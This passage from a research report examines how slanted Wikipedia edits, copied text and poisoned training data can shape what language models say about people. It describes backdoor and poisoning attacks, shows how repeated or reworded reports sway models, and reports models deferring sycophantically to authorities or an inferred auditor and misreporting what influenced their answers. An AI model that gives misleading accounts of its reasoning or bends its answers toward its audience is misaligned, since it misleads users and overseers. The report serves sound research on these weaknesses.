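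| Further training | Perplexity on campaign sections | Perplexity on random passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| On campaign sections | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| On random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The copy trained on the campaign's text scored 8.4 on that text, 32 percent lower than the other copy's 12.4. This means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 12 percent, compared with 8 percent for the other copy.

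Training on the random passages had much the same effect on those passages, with a difference of 29 percent. So the test mainly confirms that training a model on some text makes it better at predicting that text, whatever the subject. According to the paper's methods section, each copy trained on one of the two sets and then predicted both, so the 8.4 would come from text the model had just trained on. The abstract, however, describes the animal welfare text as "held-out", meaning that the model had not trained on it.

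A model can also get better at predicting the sections without learning their claims. Many of the sections probably use the same vocabulary of cages, pledges and deadlines. A model that learned only their usual wording would have lower perplexity on all of them, even if it couldn't name one company that had broken a promise.

### From 236 documents to a working chatbot

The random passages in the MAGIC and fine-tuning tests were about unrelated subjects, so almost any text on animal welfare would probably have beaten them. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the campaign's framing from its subject, and suggest comparing the edits with animal welfare text by other people. They decided against using the pre-edit entries as a control because their overlap with the edited versions would make the two groups harder to tell apart. But real training has the same overlap,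 and the relevant effect is how much an edit adds to a page the model would have trained on anyway. The best control for the false sentence about Varrold would be the same entry with that sentence replaced by one of equal length saying that the inquiry cleared her.

The researchers note that the study also didn't measure chatbot answers. The questions printed in the paper have no answers, and some are only search phrases, such as "Restaurant F animal welfare". The loss therefore appears to measure how well a model predicts the words of the question. Training a model on a restaurant's entry that mentions hens may make it better at predicting the words "animal welfare" after the restaurant's name, but might not change its answer to the question.

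The experiments differ most from real training in scale. Campaign text made up half of the documents in the MAGIC run. If the 118 sections averaged 200 tokens each, they would total 23,600 tokens, or about 1.6 billionths of a 15-trillion-token training set. Brazilek and colleagues argue that the dilution is much milder than that, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it several times. They calculate that with a weight of three and three passes, the edits would be only 1.7 times more diluted in a 15-trillion-token set than in their own setup, and they put the likely range at two to five times.

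That calculation starts from the roughly one trillion tokens on which they say the small model was originally trained. But they measured the edits' influence in a run on 236 documents. Even with nine times the exposure, the campaign's share of a 15-trillion-token set would be about 35 million times smaller than its share of that run. Influence may not shrink in proportion, and nobody has measured how much it does. Not every developer gives Wikipedia a weight of three, either. The Allen Institute gave it essentially no extra weight in *Olmo 3*.

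Brazilek and colleagues add that news stories and press releases repeat much of what the campaign wrote, which would reinforce it in a large training set. This is plausible, but if a model would have learned about a broken pledge from the trade press anyway, the Wikipedia edit made less difference.

They also claim that the edits are "already baked into" today's leading models. This depends on whether each edit was online when a developer took its snapshot, and they did not compare the edit dates with the snapshot dates. The study therefore provides decent evidence that a model can learn from edits like these, but very little evidence about whether any chatbot now answers differently because of them.

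### How often a model must meet a fact

Other researchers have studied how many times a fact has to appear in training before a model can recall it. They often invent the facts, so that the model can't have learned them anywhere else.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, made up 2,048 facts, such as that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. They wrote hundreds of short texts that stated or implied each fact in different words, and mixed them into the training data of small models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on four-choice questions rose quickly over roughly the first 300 exposures to a fact and leveled off at about 96 percent near 1,000 exposures.

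When Gaber and colleagues repeated this with invented people who had common names, accuracy rose from 60 percent to only about 87 percent. They treat that result with caution, partly because real people with the same names may have appeared in the training data.

Studies of real facts give similar numbers. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (*From Data to Knowledge*, 2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million weights on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as an aircraft and its manufacturer. The models chose the right answer 26 to 33 percent of the time for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89 percent of the time for the rest. The low group includes facts that appeared only a few times or never, so its average does not show how well the models learned facts with several hundred mentions.

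For a biography, the number of times the text mentions the person together with the claim matters most. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, also trained models with up to a billion weights on English Wikipedia. The models' recall followed the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed the subject's page views or total mentions. A hundred pages that cite Varrold's chemistry would do little to help a model learn about the inquiry.

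Larger models can learn from far fewer exposures. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted invented biographies into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. A typical biography gave details such as nationality, birthplace, college, birth date and email address. When a biography appeared 16 times in a training set of 100 billion tokens, the larger model could almost always supply a detail if the prompt included the biography up to that point. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the name.

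Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that small models can fail to learn biographies no matter how long training continues. They mixed hundreds of thousands of invented biographies with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 20 percent of the mix, models with 70 million weights learned almost none, even after about 3,000 exposures to each. When the researchers raised the share past a threshold, accuracy climbed quickly.

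| Study | Model size (weights) | Exposures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 | Nearly 100% with a detailed prompt, much lower from the name alone |
| Gaber and colleagues | 360 million | About 1,000 | Levels off at about 96% on four-choice questions |
| Christoph and colleagues | 172–432 million | Fewer than 1,024 | 26–33% |
| Christoph and colleagues | 172–432 million | 1,024 or more | 79–89% |
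| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | About 200 | Near zero |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | About 3,000 | Near zero |

Gu and colleagues have an explanation that makes these numbers less contradictory. A model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever reduces prediction errors the most. A fact that makes up a tiny share of the text isn't worth the space in a small model, even if the model encounters it thousands of times in a long run. A larger model has room left over for rarer facts. In their experiments, the minimum share of the training text that a fact needed was proportional to

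1 / M^1.152

where M is the number of weights. By this rule, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

Gottesman and colleagues found less benefit from size. Their larger models did better on common facts but hardly any better on facts that appeared in 100 passages or fewer. Their largest model had only a billion weights, so size may start to help with rare facts above that point.

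### A little-known person with a widely copied entry

Suppose a snapshot includes the false sentence about Varrold, and the developer trains on its Wikipedia text three times. If 20 republished copies of her entry remain after duplicates are removed, and the training data also includes the four reports that repeat the claim, the model will be trained on the claim 27 times.

Whether 27 exposures are enough depends on the size of the model and of the training set. Wei and colleagues found that the key factor is a text's share of the training set. A set of 15 trillion tokens is 150 times larger than their 100 billion, so a model with 8 billion weights would need about 16 × 150 = 2,400 exposures. If the rule from Gu and colleagues holds for much larger models, one with 400 billion weights would need a share about 91 times smaller, or about 26 exposures. This extrapolates far beyond the sizes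 either group tested, and the true number could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, it suggests that copying could decide whether a large model gets enough exposures, since the entry alone would supply only three.

Reworded copies of a text probably influence a model more than exact copies do. Wei and colleagues trained some models on reworded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. After many exposures, the larger of these models was better at recalling details from the name alone. Removing duplicates leaves reporters' paraphrases in place, so the copies that remain may be the ones a model learns the most from.

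When a fact appears in training also affects whether a model remembers it. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models with a billion weights forgot biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training. They remembered biographies that appeared only in the last quarter better than those spread throughout. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarizes earlier work by Chang and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Each exposure to a fact slightly improved the model's recall of it, but the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. If a developer saved Wikipedia text for the end of training, a false sentence in an old snapshot could therefore outweigh corrections that appeared earlier in training.

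Copies in other languages seem to add little. In a model that Gaber and colleagues trained on English and Arabic, training on a fact in one language helped with answers in the other only 0.9 percent as much as training on it in the language of the answer, and 5.9 percent as much in a model with 7 billion weights. An accusation that survives only in the Arabic edition should therefore have little effect on answers in English. The transfer may be greater between languages that share an alphabet, because a person's name would be spelled the same way in both.

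Wei and colleagues found that models sometimes memorized one detail from a biography but not another from the same text. A model trained on Varrold's corrected entry might therefore retain that a university investigated her but not that it cleared her. Its answer would be accurate but would leave a worse impression of her than the entry did.

The wording of the question could matter too. Asking only who Varrold is gives the model few cues, so it may not mention the inquiry. The exposure studies suggest that the model is much more likely to complete the claim if the question supplies most of it, for example by mentioning a 2022 inquiry into fabricated data. A check that asks only the simple question could therefore miss a claim the model has learned.

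People with moderate coverage are therefore the most vulnerable to a campaign aimed at training data. If Varrold's entry is the only page about her, the model will probably learn nothing from it, while a head of state's entry is one source among thousands. People in between have widely copied entries but little independent coverage, so most of what a model can learn about them comes from one page. This remains a prediction, because none of the exposure studies tested a claim that other training documents contradicted.

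### Poisoned training data

Security researchers study a more hostile version of this problem, data poisoning, in which someone plants text so that models trained on it will misbehave. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can get a malicious edit into a Wikipedia snapshot before other editors revert it, because the timing of snapshots is partly predictable. Short-lived vandalism that isn't timed this way rarely ends up in a snapshot.

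A well-timed edit could get into one snapshot without a long campaign. But it would still appear in only one document, and editors would probably remove it before reporters and other websites copied it.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase, and this one made the models produce gibberish. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant even though the larger models had trained on far more text.

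This may not conflict with the finding that a larger training set dilutes a fact, because Wei and colleagues compared models of the same size, while the backdoor study's larger models had more weights and were also trained on more text. Under the rule from Gu and colleagues, the effects of those two changes would roughly cancel out.

The backdoor result does not show that 250 web pages can change what a model says about a person. A trigger is typically a string that appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text contradicts the poisoned documents. A person's name appears in other documents, many of which may say something different. The backdoor also has to produce only one crude response to one exact phrase. To change a model's account of a person, the text has to affect answers to questions that users word in many different ways, and the new claim has to fit with everything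 else the model has learned about that person. An attacker can also write poisoned documents purely for their effect on training, while text in a Wikipedia entry has to look acceptable to other editors for long enough to be copied.

The difference is smaller for someone with an unusual name and little coverage. "Ines Varrold" might appear in only a few dozen documents, and if most of them repeat the same accusation, her name could work much like a trigger. For a chemist named John Smith, a model would also have to distinguish documents about him from documents about other John Smiths.

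## Experiments on how models resolve conflicting sources

A chatbot that searches the web for Ines Varrold may fetch both the university's notice clearing her and a newspaper profile that says she fabricated data. Researchers study this by putting conflicting passages into a model's input and recording which answer it gives. As in the training studies, they usually invent the facts in the passages.

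### Which source wins

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, organizations and other entities. The two tables in a pair differ in one detail. For example, one gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as October 15, 1986, the other gives it as August 14, 1987, and the model has to choose one.

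The researchers asked each question once with no sources named and once with a made-up source on each table. The source was a government agency (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), a newspaper, a named person or a social media account. They defined source preference as

SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to table A's answer, as a share of what it gives to both answers. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. The researchers then credit that date to the registry and the other to a social media account, and the probability rises to 0.72. The preference for the registry is 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22.

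The subtraction matters because a model may favor one date before it sees any sources. If the model had given the 1986 date 0.65 without sources, a score of 0.72 with them would mean a preference of only 0.07. Many models also favor a table for its position on the page, so Schuster and colleagues showed every pair in both orders.

All 13 models favored information with a source over information labeled as having none. The combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and named people and social media accounts last. Eleven models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both types of individual source. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age and gender made little difference.

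*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found that models also prefer some real outlets to others. The researchers showed each of 12 models two news stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which met higher journalistic standards. Larger models tended to have stronger preferences, and telling models to disregard the source mostly failed. The effect depended on the model recognizing the name. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when the service was identified by name, but in only 53 percent when it was identified by its X handle.

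### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then set one table from a government agency against multiple social media accounts, the weakest type of source, that agreed with each other. They measured how much the models' preference changed compared with its level without the extra support.

| What the model saw against one government table | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
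| The same table twice, from two different accounts | 33.90 |
| The same table twice, from one account | 30.04 |
| One table that credits both accounts | 6.17 |

When the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, even if both copies came from the same account. When it appeared once with two names on it, they stayed with the government's answer. The models' answers depended heavily on how many times the text appeared and little on how many people supported it, whereas sockpuppets can sway human editors by looking like several people.

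Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used reports from invented news outlets instead of tables. They asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, and 80 of the claims were false. Without a report, each model accepted at most 1 percent of the false claims.

| Share of false claims accepted | One report | Three identical copies | Three reworded reports | Three identical copies, with a note that they are one source |
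|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion weights) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, since they had no information to distinguish the two. The experiment therefore measures how much reporting it takes for a model to accept a claim about someone it has no prior information on. Chatbots are in roughly this position with someone like Varrold.

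The two smaller models accepted fewer false claims with ten identical copies than with three. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than their response to a single message would predict. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from 64 to 76 percent was not statistically significant, but rewording the reports raised the figure to 100 percent. Better models may therefore be easier to fool with paraphrases, such as a reporter's restatement of a claim from a Wikipedia entry, than with word-for-word copies.

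Paraphrases are also hard to filter out. Metales and colleagues' text-matching program found 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of those reworded by language models. They then checked whether a later report added new names, dates and figures. This identified 91 percent of phi4's rewrites, but only 17 percent of the real news reports that shared a source with an earlier one, because journalists usually add details of their own. The four invented reports that repeat the accusation against Varrold would probably pass this check for the same reason.

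### Attempts to reduce the effect

As the simplest remedy, Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama of the 13 models consistently returned to its original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original gave without the repetition. They combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility. When a government source conflicted with unsourced information, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. When the government source conflicted with a social media account,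 the effect fell by 78.3 percent.

The improvement carried over to kinds of source that were not in the training examples, which had included only newspapers and named people. But the researchers tested the fix on one small model and the same style of table, and they caution that it may not transfer to realistic web pages.

Labeling copies as a single source can make a model too skeptical. When Metales and colleagues added a note that three copies were one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all the false claims, but it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Gemini had accepted 64 percent of the false claims when it saw only one report, so it should have accepted about as many with the note if it was counting the copies as one report.

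Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much reports from the same source should count. In their puzzles each report is right 65 percent of the time. If a claim starts at even odds, one report makes it 65 percent likely. Three agreeing reports that err independently make it

0.65³ / (0.65³ + 0.35³) ≈ 86 percent

likely, while three exact copies leave it at 65 percent. Many real cases lie in between, because a reporter who borrows a claim may also check part of it. If the correlation between the reports' accuracy is 0.3, three agreeing reports are worth about 1.70 independent ones, and at 0.6 they are worth 1.27.

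The researchers gave these puzzles to four 2026 models, stated how reliable the reports were and how much they depended on one another, and in some prompts told the models to count each source once. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule almost perfectly and became less accurate, because the rule discarded good evidence. The size of the loss implies that their answers without the rule had been almost exactly right. The rule also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent, but more accurate when they were copies. Web pages seldom include information about how much they depend on one another, so even a model that can do this arithmetic would have to guess the degree of dependence, which is the most important number.

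### Authority and the newest models

A source's credibility still affects how recent models answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took exam questions that two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) had answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer far more often when the sentence credited it to a credible outside source than when the user claimed to believe it. One version credited "a carefully fact-checked encyclopedia entry", but the researchers pooled that version with others that credited textbooks and other reference works.

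In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted the credible source's suggestion 98 percent of the time and Opus 5 only 27 percent. Opus 5's resistance also led it to reject good corrections. A model like that might keep repeating an old accusation from its training data after retrieving the entry that corrects it.

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models that either "a subject expert" or "most people who saw this question" had chosen a particular wrong answer. Models that had been right switched to the wrong answer 41.1 percent of the time when told of the expert's choice and 12.5 percent when told of the majority's. The rate for the expert ranged from 17.0 percent for GPT-5.4 to 66.0 percent for Gemma 4. The majority appeared in only one sentence, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with evidence that repetition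 sways models. Schuster and colleagues likewise found that extra supporters had little effect unless the text itself appeared again.

Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning where they could, so they tested quick answers. But reasoning does not reliably protect models from being misled. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, on medical exam questions with misleading endorsements. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points when the endorsement came from a medical student, the least expert source, and by about 36 when it came from a board-certified physician, the most expert.

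### Two tests that use Wikipedia

For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, and labeled most of the documents with a matching web address. They treated Encyclopaedia Britannica, The New York Times and Wikipedia as reliable, and Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and unattributed conspiracy texts as unreliable.

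In one task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different numbers, and the model had to give the reliable document's number. When Wikipedia was the reliable source and Reddit the unreliable one, GPT-4o failed 26.3 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.3 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning models o4-mini and o3 3.0 and 3.5 percent. Of the five models in the published comparison, all but Gemini failed less often with Wikipedia against Reddit than with The New York Times against Reddit. This is some evidence that Wikipedia's name influences models about as much as a leading newspaper's, but the documents also differed in style, which may explain part of the result.

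The models did much worse when the only relevant document was unreliable. Ahdritz and Kleiman told them to ignore untrustworthy sources and admit when they didn't know. OpenAI's o3 still repeated the document's claim at least 99 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 37 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the source. Models therefore seem to discount an unreliable source mainly when a better one contradicts it, and there may be no better source about a little-known person.

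The test is designed to treat encyclopedias as trustworthy, which is reasonable when the alternative is fan fiction. But a model would get full marks for repeating anything on the Wikipedia page, including a campaign's wording, and would be marked wrong for reporting both sources' numbers.

Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle contradictions within Wikipedia in *WikiContradict*. They collected 261 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to flag contradictions, confirmed that 130 were valid, and wrote 253 test items from those. In one item, Wikipedia stated both that two monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and that three do. A model got full credit only if it reported both answers as conflicting and favored neither.

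Human graders scored five models on 48 of the items. The best, Llama 3 70B, was fully correct 10.4 percent of the time, and 43.8 percent when the prompt told it to take conflicting information into account. GPT-4 improved only from 6.3 to 10.4 percent. Llama improved mostly on obvious contradictions, and much less on those that required some reasoning, such as subtracting deaths from passengers to get the number of survivors.

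These models are old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the study also found a problem with asking models to look for conflicts, and newer systems could share it. When asked whether two passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 identified about 88 percent of the contradictions, but it also reported contradictions in more than half of the pairs that had none. A chatbot that makes this error could describe a settled fact about a person as disputed.

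A later benchmark suggests that newer models are not necessarily better at handling sources that disagree. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores fell by 23 to 63 percent when sources conflicted, about the same as the 20 to 62 percent drop for the older GPT-4o.

### How often models decline to choose

Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered", which is the only justified answer when two tables disagree and neither has a source. Seven of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 4 percent, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it one above 50 percent, at 59.4 percent. Naming the sources changed little for most models, but the only one above 50 percent was now Qwen2.5 14B, at 55.9 percent.

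Repeating a claim can make a model less likely to say it is unsure. When Metales and colleagues allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89 percent of the false claims after one report, 41 percent after three identical copies, and none after three reworded reports. In each case, it called the rest true. Copying therefore affects a model's answers even when the model isn't forced to pick a side.

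Researchers have had limited success in getting models to mention disagreements between sources. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes ordinary systems as choosing one document's answer without mentioning the conflict, and proposes a method that shows both sources when it can't decide between them. On a test with competing sources, the method stated the conflict in 38.8 percent of cases with a Qwen model and 30.5 percent with a Llama model.

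Asking a model afterwards what influenced its answer is also unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that when a suggestion in the prompt had changed the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it 10 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 17 percent. GPT-5.5 acknowledged it 55 percent of the time, but it also credited the suggestion in 23 percent of the cases where it had made no difference.

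### An entry copied across many sites

Models could favor a slanted Wikipedia entry that other sites copy, both because of Wikipedia's reputation and because the text is repeated. This is an inference, since Schuster and colleagues tested neither Wikipedia nor real people, and Ahdritz and Kleiman used Wikipedia's name but never repeated a passage.

Suppose a search for Varrold returns the university's notice, an old copy of her entry, and the newspaper profile and magazine column that took the accusation from the entry. The notice should have an advantage because it comes from an institution. But in the experiments, one extra copy of a table was enough to overturn a government agency's advantage, and here the accusation appears three times, in different words and twice under the names of news outlets.

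Several things could weaken the effect. Some sites may republish an entry without crediting Wikipedia, which adds repetition but not the encyclopedia's name. A search tool may drop near-identical pages, though probably not the reporters' paraphrases. Varrold's current entry would also support the university, if the chatbot retrieves it.

Researchers could test the inference by pairing the university's notice with a conflicting false claim, varying whether the claim comes from Wikipedia or an unknown site and whether it appears once or four times. Suppose the model gives the false claim a probability of 0.20 when it appears once on an unknown site, 0.35 when it appears once on Wikipedia, and 0.45 when it appears on four unknown sites. If the effects of source and repetition add up, four pages that credit Wikipedia should produce a probability of 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.60. A higher figure would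 mean that Wikipedia's standing and repetition reinforce each other. A figure near 0.45 would mean that crediting Wikipedia makes little difference once the claim is repeated.

In experiments with conflicting passages, researchers always supply both sides, so the results can't measure the effect of a campaign that deletes criticism or moves it to another page. After such a campaign, a chatbot may read only the remaining text, without the criticism that would conflict with it.

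## Audits of how models portray public figures

A chatbot can flatter or damage a politician without saying anything false, through the facts it includes and the words it uses. Many edit campaigns aim for this kind of slant, so an audit that only checks facts could miss their effect. Several research groups have scored the tone of what models write about public figures. Most found that models write more favorably about left-of-center politicians, but nobody has established how much of that comes from Wikipedia.

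### Asking for a description

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, asked 20 chatbots about 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, and the leaders of Western countries. Each chatbot answered 15 prompts per person, such as a request for the most important facts about them, producing 4,350 texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored each text as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1) toward the person. On average, the chatbots wrote more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right. Six base models, which had been pretrained but not further trained to be chatbots, leaned the same way but much less.

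Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, used a much larger and more international sample. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its description of Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US surveillance secrets, as neutral.

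How positively models described public figures varied with the language of the question and the region where the model was developed. American models answering in English were more positive than Chinese models answering in Chinese about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more positive about some Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Among American models, Google's Gemini was more positive about people associated with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more positive about those associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority.

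Differences between Wikipedia's language editions might explain some of this, but newspapers and books in those languages differ too. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models.

Their sample also leaves out little-known people, whom a campaign would probably affect most. Everyone in it had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, which would exclude Varrold. The researchers compared each description with the summary to make sure the model was describing the right person.

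### Changing only the name

Descriptions of two politicians should differ in tone if only one of them took bribes, so a difference in tone doesn't by itself show bias. To avoid this problem, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, kept the text the same and changed only the name. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news stories, then asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was negative, neutral or positive toward the person. This produced nearly 25 million answers.

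If a sentence credits someone with helping to solve a conflict, a model should give the same answer whoever that person is. The researchers measured how far each model fell short of this with entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of names for which the model gave answer k. If a model calls a sentence positive for every name, H is 0. If it calls the sentence positive for 80 percent of the names and neutral for the other 20 percent, H is about 0.72. The researchers averaged H over all the sentences.

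Every model was inconsistent in every language. The models gave more positive answers for politicians on the left, center-left and center, and more negative ones for those on the right and far right. The pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and stronger in larger models.

The researchers then replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. Most of the political pattern disappeared, so its main cause was what the models associated with the real names rather than demographics. Those associations could have come from Wikipedia, news stories or anything else in the training data. The published comparison also centers each model's scores on its own average, so it can't show whether a model rates the left too favorably, the right too harshly, or both.

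One of the seven models in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, which Rozado used to score tone in his audit. It scored the same sentences more positively when they were about left-libertarian politicians, so some of the gap that Rozado attributes to the chatbots could come from the scorer. The scorer probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since it found a much smaller one in the base models' texts, and a model that Rozado had trained to be right-wing came out leaning right. Hiding the names before scoring would help, though a description of a president is hard to make anonymous.

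Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) found the same political pattern in a larger follow-up, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, which tested 16 models on 984 politicians, as well as companies and countries, producing 1.9 billion data points. They had GPT-5.1 write sentences that contained enough evidence to settle the answer. One said that financial disclosures had revealed someone's undisclosed business ties, and the models had to decide whether it described a conflict of interest. Again, larger models were more biased. But models trained to follow instructions were less biased than base models, the opposite of what Rozado found.

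The difference between the tasks may explain this. In Rozado's audit, a model writes its own text about a politician, so training on how to write a good answer can change the tone a lot. In the follow-up, the sentence contains the answer, so a model that follows instructions well should rely more on it and less on the name.

### World leaders, and who is asking

*Do language models favor their home countries?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, audits how GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rate world leaders. The researchers asked the models to score Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping from 1 to 5 on the domestic economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. They collected between 1,200 and 10,000 responses per model.

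All four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favorably overall, and Putin and Trump unfavorably. Only DeepSeek, a Chinese model, rated Xi favorably on most issues. It rated him higher in Chinese than in English, though still below Macron. Grok rated Zelenskyy highly even though Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, was publicly criticizing him at the time, so an owner's opinions don't automatically show up in a model.

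The researchers distinguish bias in the training data from guardrails, the restrictions a developer places on a model's answers. DeepSeek's reasoning about how to rate Xi routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, but its final answer did not mention those topics. This is better evidence of a developer's influence than the rating itself, which favorable Chinese news coverage could also explain. Thousands of responses give a precise average for each leader, but six leaders are too few to establish a general preference for the left or the right.

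A model's answers can also change depending on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models answered opinion surveys, sometimes after being told that the person asking was a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. The models moved right for the Republican eight times as far as they moved left for the Democrat. The researchers conclude that ordinary audits partly measure how models adapt to the kind of person they expect to run an audit. A simpler explanation for at least some of the asymmetry is that a model already answering like a typical Democrat has little room to move further left. Either way, an audit that never varies the asker measures only how a model answers one kind of asker. The surveys were about policy, so the effect on descriptions of people could be larger or smaller.

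### An encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia, which xAI launched in October 2025, is a special case because a model writes its entries. Musk, who had called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", presented Grokipedia as a more truthful alternative. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to a count quoted in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026).

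Much of Grokipedia's original text came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech downloaded 883,858 entries, nearly the whole site, within days of its launch. About 56 percent carried a notice saying the content was adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers converted passages from both encyclopedias into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were. Entries with the notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some entries without the notice were copied word for word, in one case including a typo.

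Changing a single word can reverse what a sentence says about someone without lowering the similarity score much, and a score of 0.90 doesn't mean 90 percent of the words are the same. Entries on members of the US Congress and the British Parliament, and on controversial topics, were less similar to Wikipedia than other entries were.

Grokipedia could therefore keep a campaign's wording in some entries even after Wikipedia's editors correct it, and remove it from others. Koch and Posztos also report that Grokipedia has not reviewed readers' suggested edits since around April 2026, which leaves the people it describes with fewer ways to get errors fixed.

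Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's entries cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent of Wikipedia's. Unsurprisingly, Wikipedia does better by its own editors' ratings, which are disputed. Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he says he did this research independently. But Wikipedia also did better on a set of outside ratings, with sources that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 for reliability receiving 27.4 percent of its citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's.

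Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia entries with their Grokipedia counterparts in September 2026 and report that newer versions of Grokipedia appear to rely less on Wikipedia's text. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources, and more user-generated content and publications by advocacy groups and think tanks. Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's. These results may not conflict, because Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each citation by the work it named, looked beyond the top 100 domains, and used a different sample almost a year later.

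### Two audits of politicians' entries

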